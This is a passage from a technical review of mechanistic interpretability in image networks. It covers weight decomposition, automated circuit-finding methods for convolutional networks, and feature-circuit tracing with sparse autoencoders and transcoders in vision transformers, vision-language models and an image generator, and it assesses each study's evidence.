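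A small example shows what this could reveal. Neuron 1 outputs 1 for both dogs and cars, and neuron 2 outputs 1 for cars only. Their weights to two later neurons, P and Q, split as follows:

| Connection | Dog component | Car component | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 to P | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 to Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 to P | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 to Q | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A car excites P even though neuron 2, which detects only cars, has a weight of −1 to P. The car activates both neurons, so P receives 2 − 1 = 1. The dog component contributes 2 − 2 = 0 for a car, so the car component alone gives the correct input of 1. For a dog, only the dog component contributes.

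*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter condition. The components that matter for an input must give the right output whichever of the other components are included, so a decomposition can't succeed just because unwanted effects cancel when the others are all present or all absent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that this condition should also prevent one feature from splitting into several, and that the method suits any architecture. So far, researchers have demonstrated it mainly on toy models and language models. InceptionV1's curve and circle detectors would be a useful test because researchers already know much about how they work.

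The assumption that weights add up may not always hold. In their note on toy models, Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that share one number, one as positive values and the other as negative. If the network has to double both features, each needs a weight of 2, but they can share a single weight of 2 rather than 2 + 2 = 4. One could treat the shared weight as one component, though this is less natural when features share their weights only partly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that the assumption holds approximately in the networks it studied.

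A last option is to change the network so that its weights are easier to split. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) applies the bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues to convolutional networks that choose actions. For any chosen output direction, the weights break down exactly into a set of filters, and the output for a patch x of the layer's input is:

Σ λᵢ × (fᵢ · x)²

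Each filter fᵢ is the same size as the convolution's window and covers all its input channels. λᵢ determines whether the filter excites or inhibits the output. Because of the square, a filter responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite. A single filter for "left minus right" could therefore represent a boundary with finer texture on either side, or a dog head facing either way. The expanded weights would be zero in these cases. The filters describe the bilinear network exactly, but a network trained with ReLUs may use different filters.

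## Finding pathways automatically in convolutional networks

The Circuits team spent months studying the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, and InceptionV1 has about a thousand times as many neurons. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the search for connections. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes one common strategy as "where-then-what", in which researchers first find a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour, then ask what that part computes. The Circuits team worked in the opposite order, identifying the neurons before reading the weights. The automatic methods start from different things, such as a single channel or a handful of photographs, and define connections differently.

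### Deleting what a channel does not need

Hamblin and colleagues start from one channel and delete most of the weight grids that lead to it. For a fixed number of surviving grids, they want the channel's responses to change as little as possible:

minimise Σ |f(x) − f′(x)|, summed over images x

Here f is the channel's response in the full network and f′ is its response after pruning. The remaining grids keep their original weights, because retraining could create a circuit that the network never had.

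Nobody can try every combination. Channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 12,864 grids upstream, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them. The method therefore scores each grid separately. Applied to its input channel, a grid produces a map of contributions to the later neuron. If a is the value at one position of this map, the grid's score on an image is:

score = average of |a × ∂f/∂a| over all positions

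A grid that contributes 4 where the gradient is 0.5 scores 2, while one that contributes 10 where the gradient is 0.01 scores 0.1. Because the score is the absolute value of the contribution times the gradient, an inhibitory grid can score as highly as an excitatory one. The computer adds up each grid's scores over many images and keeps the grids with the highest totals. Two related scores, which multiply weights by gradients instead, worked about as well.

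Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlation between original and pruned responses at 13 levels of pruning. For channel 56, 13 grids were enough for a high correlation, so the whole path back to the pixels fits in one diagram. The thickest connections detect a magenta dot in the middle right of the window. The channel's feature visualization had suggested something far more complex, so a person relying on that picture alone could easily have misjudged what the channel detects.

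They also pruned all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In a version of AlexNet that they had trained further to favour small weights, every channel's correlation stayed above 0.99 after they removed half of its grids. This result is less impressive because 18% to 46% of the grids in each layer after the first were already close to zero.

Correlation is also a lenient test. A circuit whose responses are a tenth of the original size still scores 1, and so does one that inverts every response, because the researchers used the absolute value of the correlation. The next layer of the network can't undo these changes, although a person easily can.

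Extreme pruning can break every path from the pixels to the target. This happened to 5.7% of the circuits in the further-trained AlexNet with 1% of the grids left, and to 80.7% with 0.1% left. The scoring method makes such breaks likely because each grid is scored with the rest of the network in place, so pruning can keep one grid on a path and remove the next.

The scores depend on the images, so the same method can be used to find the part of a circuit that handles one kind of picture. Hamblin and colleagues used it to separate the arcs of AlexNet's circle detector, and to separate terriers from metal cylinders in a polysemantic neuron. As a control for the polysemantic neuron, they mixed the two kinds of picture, split the mixture at random and pruned for each half. The two circuits were largely the same, whereas the terrier and cylinder circuits shared mainly their first-layer grids.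 This shows that pruning on a small set of images does not by itself produce separate circuits.

### Circuits for whole categories

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended this approach to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, each of which gives the score for one category. They scored connections by their contribution to a unit's output, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and rated the remaining circuit with a measure they call circuit substitution accuracy. Keeping a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score.

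Light pruning raised the score, which peaked at a median of 188.0% of the unpruned value with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. For example, a "bicycle" unit might receive +5 from wheels and −3 from faces. Its total for a photograph of a child on a bicycle is then 2, and deleting the face connection raises it to 5. The pruned unit is better at finding this bicycle, but it also loses whatever benefit the inhibition provided.

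The overlap between category circuits ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Both extremes depend partly on circuit size. If overlap means the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits, two random circuits that each contain 5% of the connections would overlap by about 2.6%, and two that each contain 2% would overlap by about 1%. The network can still distinguish two categories with nearly identical circuits because each output unit has its own final weights.

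### Starting from example images

A researcher may be interested in a concept without knowing which neuron represents it. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues begin with a few images of the concept and trace what they call functional connectivity, meaning how activity in one layer depends on activity in the layer before. The connection from neuron m to neuron n in the next layer gets the score:

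score(m → n) = |m| × ∂‖n‖/∂m, averaged over the images

‖n‖ is the overall size of neuron n's output map. An earlier neuron scores highly only if it is active on the images and affects the later neuron.

The researcher decides how many neurons, k, to keep in each layer. The algorithm first picks the k neurons in the earliest layer whose scores with all neurons in the next layer have the highest total. In each later layer, it picks the k neurons with the strongest links to those already chosen. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing each layer's neurons again by their links to the chosen neurons in adjacent layers, until the selection stops changing. The sweeps remove neurons whose strong connections are mostly to neurons outside the circuit.

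With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, the method found the car detector that Olah and colleagues had described in mixed4c of InceptionV1, along with its wheel, window and car body inputs in mixed4b. It also found other car neurons, including some in mixed4d, where Olah and colleagues had found the car signal spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Rajaram and colleagues illustrate these neurons with the photographs that activate them most, which should show dogs if the neurons mainly detect dogs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different neurons.

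To test whether circuits play a causal role, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset, CatFish, in which they knew what the intermediate concepts should be. Each image shows objects from two ImageNet categories side by side on a plain background, and the correct label is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They trained InceptionV1 further on 20 such pairs and searched for the circuit of each concept. Then they set the circuit's neurons in one layer to zero, calculated the next layer, and restored the neurons outside the circuit in that next layer to their original values. This cuts the connections within the circuit and leaves the others intact.

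As expected, cutting the tabby circuit mainly harmed the categories that include a tabby. Cutting a concept's circuit lowered accuracy on categories with that concept much more than cutting the most active neurons did, and accuracy on the other categories rose slightly. Cutting random neurons or neurons with large weights made almost no difference. The errors are even stronger evidence that the damage was specific, because general damage would be unlikely to remove one concept and leave another. With the sports car circuit cut, the network responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by spreading its guesses about evenly over all the categories with a loafer.

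The failure of the large-weight neurons is only weak evidence against tracing by hand. Selecting by weight size alone would pick the same neurons for every concept, while a person starts from a neuron already known to detect something. CatFish is also an easy case, because the categories reward a network for keeping the two concepts separate. In the ordinary InceptionV1, Rajaram and colleagues replaced the signals in the car circuit with those from a photograph of bananas. This changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits found by other methods.

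The researchers also applied the method to CLIP, which can misclassify an image because of words written on it. They searched for a text circuit using 50 unrelated photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them. Before they removed this circuit, CLIP chose the right colour for only 3% of pictures of real traffic lights labelled with the wrong colour. Removing it, about 6% of the edges in one layer, raised this to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so the 87% may somewhat overstate the effect, but the choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

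### Connections between groups

The methods so far treat channels as the units, which causes problems when several channels share a concept. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses clusters of image pieces instead. It takes 50 images of one category and divides each into regions where a late layer's activity is similar. It then divides each region again using the layer before, continuing through earlier layers. Each piece is sent through the network on its own, and pieces that produce similar activity in a layer are grouped together. The centre of a group, q, stands for a concept in that layer.

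To connect an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate pieces showing the earlier concept from random images. The direction v perpendicular to its boundary points towards the concept. For each piece that shows the later concept, they calculate:

S = −∇‖F(z) − q‖ · v

Here z is the piece's activity in the earlier layer, and F computes the later layer's activity from it. S is positive if a small step along v brings the later layer's activity closer to q. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but it is needed to match the accompanying explanation.) The weight of the connection is the share of pieces for which S is positive. For example, if S is positive for 45 out of 50 pieces, the weight is 0.9.

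This weight measures how consistent an influence is, regardless of its strength. Chance would give a value of 0.5, and Kowal and colleagues discard connections whose weights are statistically indistinguishable from that. A value near 0 means that the earlier concept reliably pushes the network away from the later one, a form of inhibition. But the diagrams use darker lines for larger values, so consistent inhibition looks like a weak connection.

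The results for VGG16, another convolutional network, are easy to follow. In its diagram for "tow truck", a concept for wheels and one for asphalt combine into "wheel on the road". In three networks examined at every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through and fell to about two at the end, typically one for the object and one for its background. A diagram of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one of all layers takes about 36 hours.

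Suppressing the discovered concepts reduced accuracy more than suppressing random directions did, which is evidence for the diagram's nodes. The evidence for its connections is weaker. When the researchers showed the network the image pieces for each concept, concepts with stronger paths to the category had higher total scores for it. But the total favors concepts with many pieces, and the test covers whole paths rather than individual connections.

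Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, go back to channels but look for several groups of them in a single image. They start from channels whose activity on the image is in the top 1% for the dataset and work forwards. A connection has to pass two tests. For the first, they set the earlier channel to zero and measure how much the activity of each channel in the next layer falls. Each channel's score is its fall divided by the total fall, with increases counted as zero. If two channels fall by 3 and 1 and another rises by 2, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The second test uses the share of the earlier channel's most activating images that are also among the later channel's. It removes links between channels that affect each other but seem to have different meanings.

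A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Kwon and colleagues then removed all the circuits found for an image and compared the network's output score with the effect of removing equally many other channels, averaged over 100 images:

| Channels removed from ResNet-50 | Average output score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.17 |
| Random | 15.66 |
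| Outside the circuits | 16.12 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 |

The difference is large, but the method starts with unusually active channels, and removing those would do more damage than removing random ones even if the connections between them were wrong. A second experiment removed connections in order of their scores. Rajaram and colleagues' method produced slightly steeper curves, so it was slightly better at ranking the connections that matter for the output. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% considered the connections appropriate. Such impressions are weak evidence, so the removal experiments matter more.

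Two other methods are closer to reading weights. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) first find a small part of an image that preserves the network's answer, then connect the most active channels. They score each connection by the total size of its weight grid multiplied by the earlier channel's activity. Their evidence is mainly example diagrams. *ConceptFlow* (2025) describes each pair of filters in neighbouring layers with a table of transitions between their concepts. These tables could help with polysemantic neurons.

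### Which connections they would find for a circle

The toy circle detector, which has one +1 and one −1 in each of its eight weight grids, illustrates how the methods differ. In this example, the image is a clean circle. The analysis below is based on the methods' definitions, and no experiment has confirmed it.

| Method | What counts as a connection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | A weight grid whose contribution affects the chosen channel | All eight grids, each with its negative weight |
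| Rajaram and colleagues | An earlier neuron's activity times its effect on the later one | The first k arcs, with other neurons active on the images |
| Andrade and colleagues | A connection that contributes to a category's score | The arcs, if the category depends on the circle detector |
| Kowal and colleagues | How consistently one concept moves the network towards another | A link from "arc" to "rim", with no position |
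| Kwon and colleagues | A fall after removal, plus shared top images | Only arcs whose top images also show circles |
| Suhail and colleagues | Grid size times the earlier channel's activity | All eight grids, whatever their signs |

With k = 5, the method of Rajaram and colleagues would drop three of the eight arcs because it keeps only five. They name this fixed size as their method's main limitation. The shared-image test of Kwon and colleagues is poorly suited to shapes. The photographs that most excite an arch detector may show bridges and doorways, while those for a circle detector show wheels, so the test could reject a part because it does not resemble the whole. Some arcs might still pass, since the threshold is only the average overlap in the layer.

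The methods differ most in how they treat inhibition. A neuron that only inhibits the circle detector, such as one that detects the sides of a square, has a negative gradient. Rajaram and colleagues' score would then be negative and the neuron would be dropped, while Kwon and colleagues set the corresponding score to zero. Hamblin and colleagues' method could keep the neuron, but only if some of the images contain squares. Even when the images trigger inhibition, the method can miss it. On a tangle of wire with every arc at every position, the +1 and −1 in each curve channel's grid cancel, so all eight grids score zero, although their negative weights keep the detector from firing.

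None of the scores shows that the curves form a ring. To see that arches count at the top and bowls at the bottom, a person still has to look at the weights inside the grids, and only some of the methods select grids.

### What a small circuit leaves out

A list of connections that preserves a response can still be unreadable. A diagram can show thirteen grids, but 5% of the 12,864 grids behind the same channel would be 643, and some of the neurons between them may be polysemantic. Pruning selects grids by their effect on the response, whether or not a person can explain what they do. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, in which some strong connections remain hard to interpret.

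There may also be several equally good answers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. Component v₁ alone reproduces it perfectly, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, by a different calculation. A search that starts with the whole network and deletes one component at a time would find neither circuit. After it deletes v₆, removing any one of the remaining five components changes the output, so the search stops with five components when one would be enough.

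The circuits found in trained networks also depend on the method. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled their scores so that every layer had the same range, their circuits kept about 35% to 60% of AlexNet's first-layer grids instead of almost all of them. The rescaling preserved some channels' responses better and others worse, so neither version is clearly right. Rajaram and colleagues found that their circuits overlapped little with the most active neurons on the same images. In the language model GPT-2, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one method found circuits with less than half as many connections as those from two other methods, at equal faithfulness. The same paper notes that researchers still tend to report a circuit as if it were the only explanation.

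A circuit that matches the full network on test images may also stop matching when those images change slightly. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four small image networks and checked mathematically whether each circuit stayed close to the full network for every possible small change to the images. When they found circuits in the usual way, by testing on sampled images, between 9.5% and 46.5% passed, depending on the network. This standard is severe, since a circuit fails if it strays too far on a single input. When the researchers built the check into the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 in one network. But the search in that network took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and such checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

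## Tracing the same connections in vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which have no counterpart to the 5 × 5 grid in which a person can see an arc of positive weights. Researchers can still find out which earlier features make a later one fire, but usually only for one image at a time. Most of them analyze a substitute model whose parts are easier to read than the original network's.

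### Patches, attention and a running total

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. The common ViT-B/16 design divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, and converts every patch into a list of 768 numbers. It also adds a list that belongs to no patch, called the class token, and uses it at the end to predict the category.

The lists then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, attention moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each patch separately. Both add their output to the list that is already there instead of replacing it. A patch's list is therefore a running total of everything the earlier layers have written to it, which researchers call the residual stream:

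list after the layer = list before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in a layer. For patch p, it computes:

output(p) = Σ A(p, q) × V x(q), summed over all patches q

Here x(q) is the list at patch q, V is a fixed matrix of weights, and A(p, q) is the share of p's attention that goes to q. For each patch p, the shares add up to 1. The head calculates the shares separately for each image by comparing the lists at p and q.

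The effect of an arch detector at one patch on a circle detector at another is thus a fixed number multiplied by a share that changes with the image, whereas a convolution would use the same weight for every image. If the fixed number is 2 and the share is 0.5, each unit of arch activity adds 1 to the circle detector. In another image, where the share is 0.05, each unit adds only 0.1.

The network can still learn where things are, because each list also carries information about its patch's position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (September 2025) reports that some early features fire on a particular row, column or patch whatever the picture shows, and that together they cover the whole grid. Several of them feed into L3#509 (feature 509 in layer 3, counting layers from zero), which detects the left side of an object. These early features give positions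 within the picture, but a circle detector needs positions relative to the circle's centre. Attention could compute those, but unlike convolution, it isn't designed to do so in the same way everywhere in the picture.

Patch borders add another irregularity. L0#5, an early detector for L-shaped corners, fires when a corner lies inside a single patch but not when the same corner spans several.

### The residual replacement model

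The 2025 study describes the running total in terms of readable features and traces the connections between them. It focuses on a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs and repeats much of the work in CLIP and DINOv2.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the running total at each layer, choosing settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild goes into an error term, which counts as one more node in that layer. The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 across the three networks. In a blind comparison, they and 16 people from outside the field both rated the features as easier to interpret than single neurons. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name, since some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

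A connection between two features consists of a separate effect for every pair of patches, which makes 38,416 effects when there are 196 patches. The method averages each feature over the patches, so that one number represents the whole connection. This makes the connections easier to read, since many patches carry similar features, and faster to compute, since a mathematical shortcut gives the total without computing the separate effects. Scoring an image takes a few seconds, about 1/200 of the time it would otherwise take.

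To score each connection, the researchers used attribution patching with the median as the replacement value. Plain gradients are unreliable in vision transformers, partly because of normalisation. Each autoencoder first normalises its input, a list of numbers, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, the list 3 and −3 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so it becomes 1 and −1. Doubling both numbers gives the same result, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the original numbers seem to contribute nothing. Treating the standard deviation as fixed at 3 gives contributions of 3/3 = 1 and −3/3 = −1, which account for the whole result. The researchers made this correction for the autoencoders. For the attention and normalisation steps inside the transformer, they used LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales the paths that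 disrupt the gradient.

They then selected features by working backwards from the target. In the last layer, they kept the k features with the largest effect on the category's score. In the layer before, they kept the k features with the strongest connections to those already chosen, and so on down to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its connections to everything in the next layer. Suppose feature A's connections total 1 to the chosen features and 9 to others, while feature B's total 4, all to chosen features. A ranks higher under the older rule, by 10 to 4, but B ranks higher under the new one, by 4 to 1, which makes more sense if the aim is to explain the chosen features.

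### From contrasts to an upper-half curve

The target can also be a feature instead of a category. For L3#801, which responds to upper-half curves, the circuit starts with colour contrast features in layer 0. These combine into a line detector, L1#299, and line detectors combine into a curve detector, L2#579. Curve and line detectors then combine into L3#801. The order is the same as in InceptionV1's curve pathway. Circuits for curve features in DINOv2 and CLIP also combine lines at different angles.

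The researchers had checked separately that the network has curve detectors. They drew curves of different angles and curvatures inside the patches and plotted each feature's highest response at each angle. Each detector responded most strongly at a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. Because the plot keeps only the highest response, it would not reveal a feature that responds to just one curvature.

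The evidence for the connections is weaker than it was for InceptionV1. Nobody has rebuilt this circuit by hand, and the study reports no experiment that removes L1#299 or L2#579 to see how L3#801 changes. The diagram also leaves out the positions of the lines, which distinguish an arch from a bowl. If the curve is larger than a patch, averaging over patches could give an arch detector and a bowl detector the same list of inputs. Less of this information is lost when the curve fits inside one patch, because the features can encode where in the patch a line lies.

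### Two scores that disagree

The researchers evaluated circuits for categories on 1,500 photographs. The table shows the results for the supervised network, including their own version of Rajaram and colleagues' method, which links neighbouring layers without regard to the category's score.

| How the features were chosen | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Plain gradients, older selection rule | 64.9% | 46.9% |
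| Plain gradients, new selection rule | 74.2% | 48.6% |
| Corrected gradients, new selection rule | 94.1% | 54.5% |
| Method of Rajaram and colleagues | 56.3% | 57.2% |

With corrected gradients, the chosen features preserve 94.1% of the category's score. But removing them from one layer reduces the activity of the chosen features in later layers by only 54.5%. The rest of that activity must come from elsewhere, such as features outside the circuit or the error terms. The circuit therefore includes nearly everything the answer needs, but explains only about half of how its later features arise. The second result matters more for finding out whether curves produce a circle feature.

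Both numbers are averages over circuit sizes ranging from none of the features to all of them, so neither is the score of any one diagram. The published category diagrams show three features per layer, near the small end of that range.

Rajaram and colleagues' method has the highest causality but much lower faithfulness. This makes sense because it looks for features that strongly drive the next layer, and those are not always the ones that matter for the category. The corrected gradients also explain much of the success. When the researchers built circuits from single neurons, the correction raised faithfulness from 26.3% to 61.4%, a larger gain than for features.

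### An apple, a tennis ball and a freight car

In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers mainly contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines the colour with the shape.

Many of the strong connections in this circuit link features that point in nearly the same direction in neighbouring layers. In all but three of the steps between layers, the heaviest connection leads to the most similar feature in the next layer. Features that simply persist in a running total produce this pattern. The green feature, for example, is still there one layer later because nothing removed it. A heavy line in such a diagram may therefore mean that the network kept an existing feature rather than building a new one.

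The step from layer 3 to layer 4 is a better candidate for combining features. Two layer 3 features connect to L4#58 with about equal strength, and their directions are moderately similar to its own (0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is identical). Their sum has a similarity of 0.62, but another layer 3 feature reaches 0.68 by itself, so these numbers alone do not show whether L4#58 is a combination.

CLIP's circuit for a tennis ball comes closest to assembling a circle from curves. One layer 4 feature (L4#703) responds to the edges on both sides of the ball, and another (L4#1406) responds to its lower edge. Both lead to L5#540, a feature for a round object. The study does not report the simple test of removing the two edge features and checking whether L5#540 still responds to balls.

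The paper does report a removal test for misleading connections. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti, and the network's freight car feature, L10#1534, has inputs for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven categories, the researchers used a single photograph to find one misleading feature, then removed it. They measured how well the network could tell photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading content. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses each category's whole training set reached 0.917. This is good evidence that the network relied on the misleading features, but it does not test whether the container and wheel connections matter as drawn.

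### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes what the running total contains at one point, but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder does the MLP's job. It takes the MLP's input, x, and predicts the MLP's output using a small number of active features:

fᵢ(x) = eᵢ · x + cᵢ for the k highest-scoring features, and 0 for the rest

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

As in a sparse autoencoder, eᵢ is the encoder direction and dᵢ the decoder direction, which here is what the feature adds to the running total. Later layers receive that total, so the direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t at the same patch is:

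fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

For example, if dₛ = (2, 1) and eₜ = (1, 1), the product in brackets is 3, and an activation of 4 contributes 12. This is InceptionV1's formula for the weight between two directions, without the matrix W, because the running total carries the feature forward unchanged. The product in brackets is the same for every image, so transcoders recover something like a fixed weight. However, the formula treats normalisation as simple scaling, and any path through attention also depends on the shares, which change with the image.

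A cross-layer transcoder predicts each MLP's output from the features of that MLP's layer and all earlier layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, April 2026) trains such transcoders on two versions of CLIP and reports the effect of replacing the real MLPs' outputs with the predicted ones. The figures below are for the version with patches 32 pixels wide, which classified photographs from 100 ImageNet categories with 80.42% accuracy with its original MLPs.

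| MLPs replaced | Where | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | Patches and class token | 80.74% | 80.58% |
| All twelve | Class token only | 80.46% | 80.86% |
| All twelve | Patches and class token | 70.10% | 68.90% |

In the middle row, the original network still processes every patch, so the good result there doesn't show that the transcoders can imitate patches well. Lines and curves are properties of patches, mostly in the early layers, and the last row shows that the transcoders imitate patches least well. Errors also build up, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. The version with 16-pixel patches lost less accuracy, and with one type of transcoder its accuracy fell only from 84.34% to 83.12%.

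Cross-layer transcoders were no more accurate than ordinary ones when they replaced every MLP, but they have the advantage of dividing each MLP's output into contributions from different layers. At the patches, each layer's own features accounted for most of its output, while the class token drew on many layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this division by altering the final layer's output. On the ImageNet photographs, removing the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy about as much as removing the top one. The experiment ranks whole layers, and Chatzoudis and colleagues leave the tracing of individual concepts, and all of attention, to future work.

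### From fire to anger

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues used ordinary transcoders to trace how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise ideas that have no fixed appearance. An icon for "angry", for example, may show a face and flames. They hypothesised that the network first detects such concrete things, then uses them to recognise the abstract idea.

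They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced circuits for 3,000 of them. The target starts with a credit of 1, which it passes back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If two features contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 and pass these on in the same way. A feature that contributes −2 receives no credit, so these circuits contain no inhibition.

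The average circuit had 162 features. Features for colours and simple shapes received the most credit throughout, while the share for objects, written text and abstract ideas grew gradually with depth. CLIP had a separate route through features for lettering when icons had the word written on them. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

The labels call for some caution because the labelling method removes any that would look out of place. A language model listed the words that applied to each icon, and Ding and colleagues labelled each feature with the words that best matched its activity across icons. For each icon, they then dropped the words that did not apply to it. This keeps a feature for both red things and circles from being labelled "circle" when the icon has no circle, but it also hides labels that don't fit. People judged 74.6% of the traced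 links between a concrete word and the abstract one to be meaningful, compared with 22.9% when the abstract word came from another icon. But almost any word that describes an icon for "angry" will have something to do with anger, so a fairer comparison would use words from the same icon, attached to features outside the circuit.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Adding noise to the circuit's features made the right answer much less likely, while adding it to the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, the comparison does not control for how active the features were, and about 95% of features are inactive on any given icon.

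Ding and colleagues also tried keeping only the circuit, which did no better on its own than a random circuit of the same size. They then restored the other features in order of activity. The target's score recovered to 50% of normal when 3% of these features were restored, and to 98% when 4% were. With a random circuit in place of the real one, the score did not recover even after all the other features were restored. The traced features are therefore necessary but far from sufficient. If the 4% refers to all 589,824 features in CLIP's transcoders, it is about 23,600 features, or most of those active on a typical icon.

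These transcoders allow 1,024 active features at each patch, compared with 128 in those of Chatzoudis and colleagues. Replacing all twelve MLPs with them lowered CLIP's accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The tests differ, but allowing more active features probably helps preserve accuracy, although it also leaves more features to explain.

### Models that also use language

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In one such model, Gemma-3-4B, an image encoder turns the picture into 256 lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained transcoders only for the language model, so their trace does not include any assembly of curves into circles inside the encoder.

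The February study by Yang and colleagues relied on people to group features into circuits. In one test, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth, the model's output changed to Earth. They also traced why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for hands strongly activated the circuit for "five", while visual features for the digit 6 stayed weak. These are individual cases, and the study did not measure how often such interventions work. Computing when the features of one graph are active took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

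In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same model, using each to pick out the patches behind a word in a caption. In their examples, blanking the patches chosen with transcoders reduced the word's probability more. As a control, they paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs, and blanking patches then changed almost nothing. This is reassuring about the model but provides little evidence about the method, since blanking any other patches would presumably have changed nothing either. They also tried to predict false answers from the shape of the traced graphs. They scored 0.68 on 150 answers, where 0.5 is guessing, which is a modest result from a small sample.

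Image generators work in the other direction, from text to picture. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, which turns random noise into an image in four steps. Across 20 features on the image side, the share of influence that came from the text fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat in the June study removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

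Their graphs keep negative connections, and one of these prompted a test. A text feature that fires on the word "dog" appeared to inhibit features for cats. Suppressing only the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 images. Suppressing them less strongly and also reversing the text feature produced a cat in 13 of 36. An annotator labelled the images without knowing which intervention each had received. The two conditions also differed in how strongly the dog features were suppressed, so the comparison does not completely isolate the inhibition, but weaker suppression is unlikely to explain the extra cats.

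### The substitute and its remainder

All these feature circuits describe a network that researchers have partly rewritten. The error nodes keep the sums correct, but nobody can say what an error node detects, and their share can be large. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs for image features, readable features carried 46% of the influence on the target, and error nodes carried 30%. These error nodes include what the transcoders failed to predict and paths left untraced when the search reached its limit. The readable share was 84% for text features, so image features are harder to explain. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error term seems to play a large part in two of the steps between layers.

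Graphs built with frozen attention also don't show why the network attended to a particular patch. Mazur and colleagues and Yang and colleagues hold the attention shares at their values for one input to get exact sums, so their graphs show what moved from one patch to another. If a circle detector finds its arcs by directing attention to the right places, these graphs would omit the most important part of the explanation.

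Żukowska and colleagues avoid the substitute by using the original attention heads and MLPs as the nodes of their circuits. To keep the search manageable, they treat all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, which divides the number of possible connections by roughly the number of heads in a layer. There is no error term, but the nodes are much coarser, so finding a connection from one layer's MLP to a later layer's attention does not show whether it carries information about curves.

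### A ring without positions

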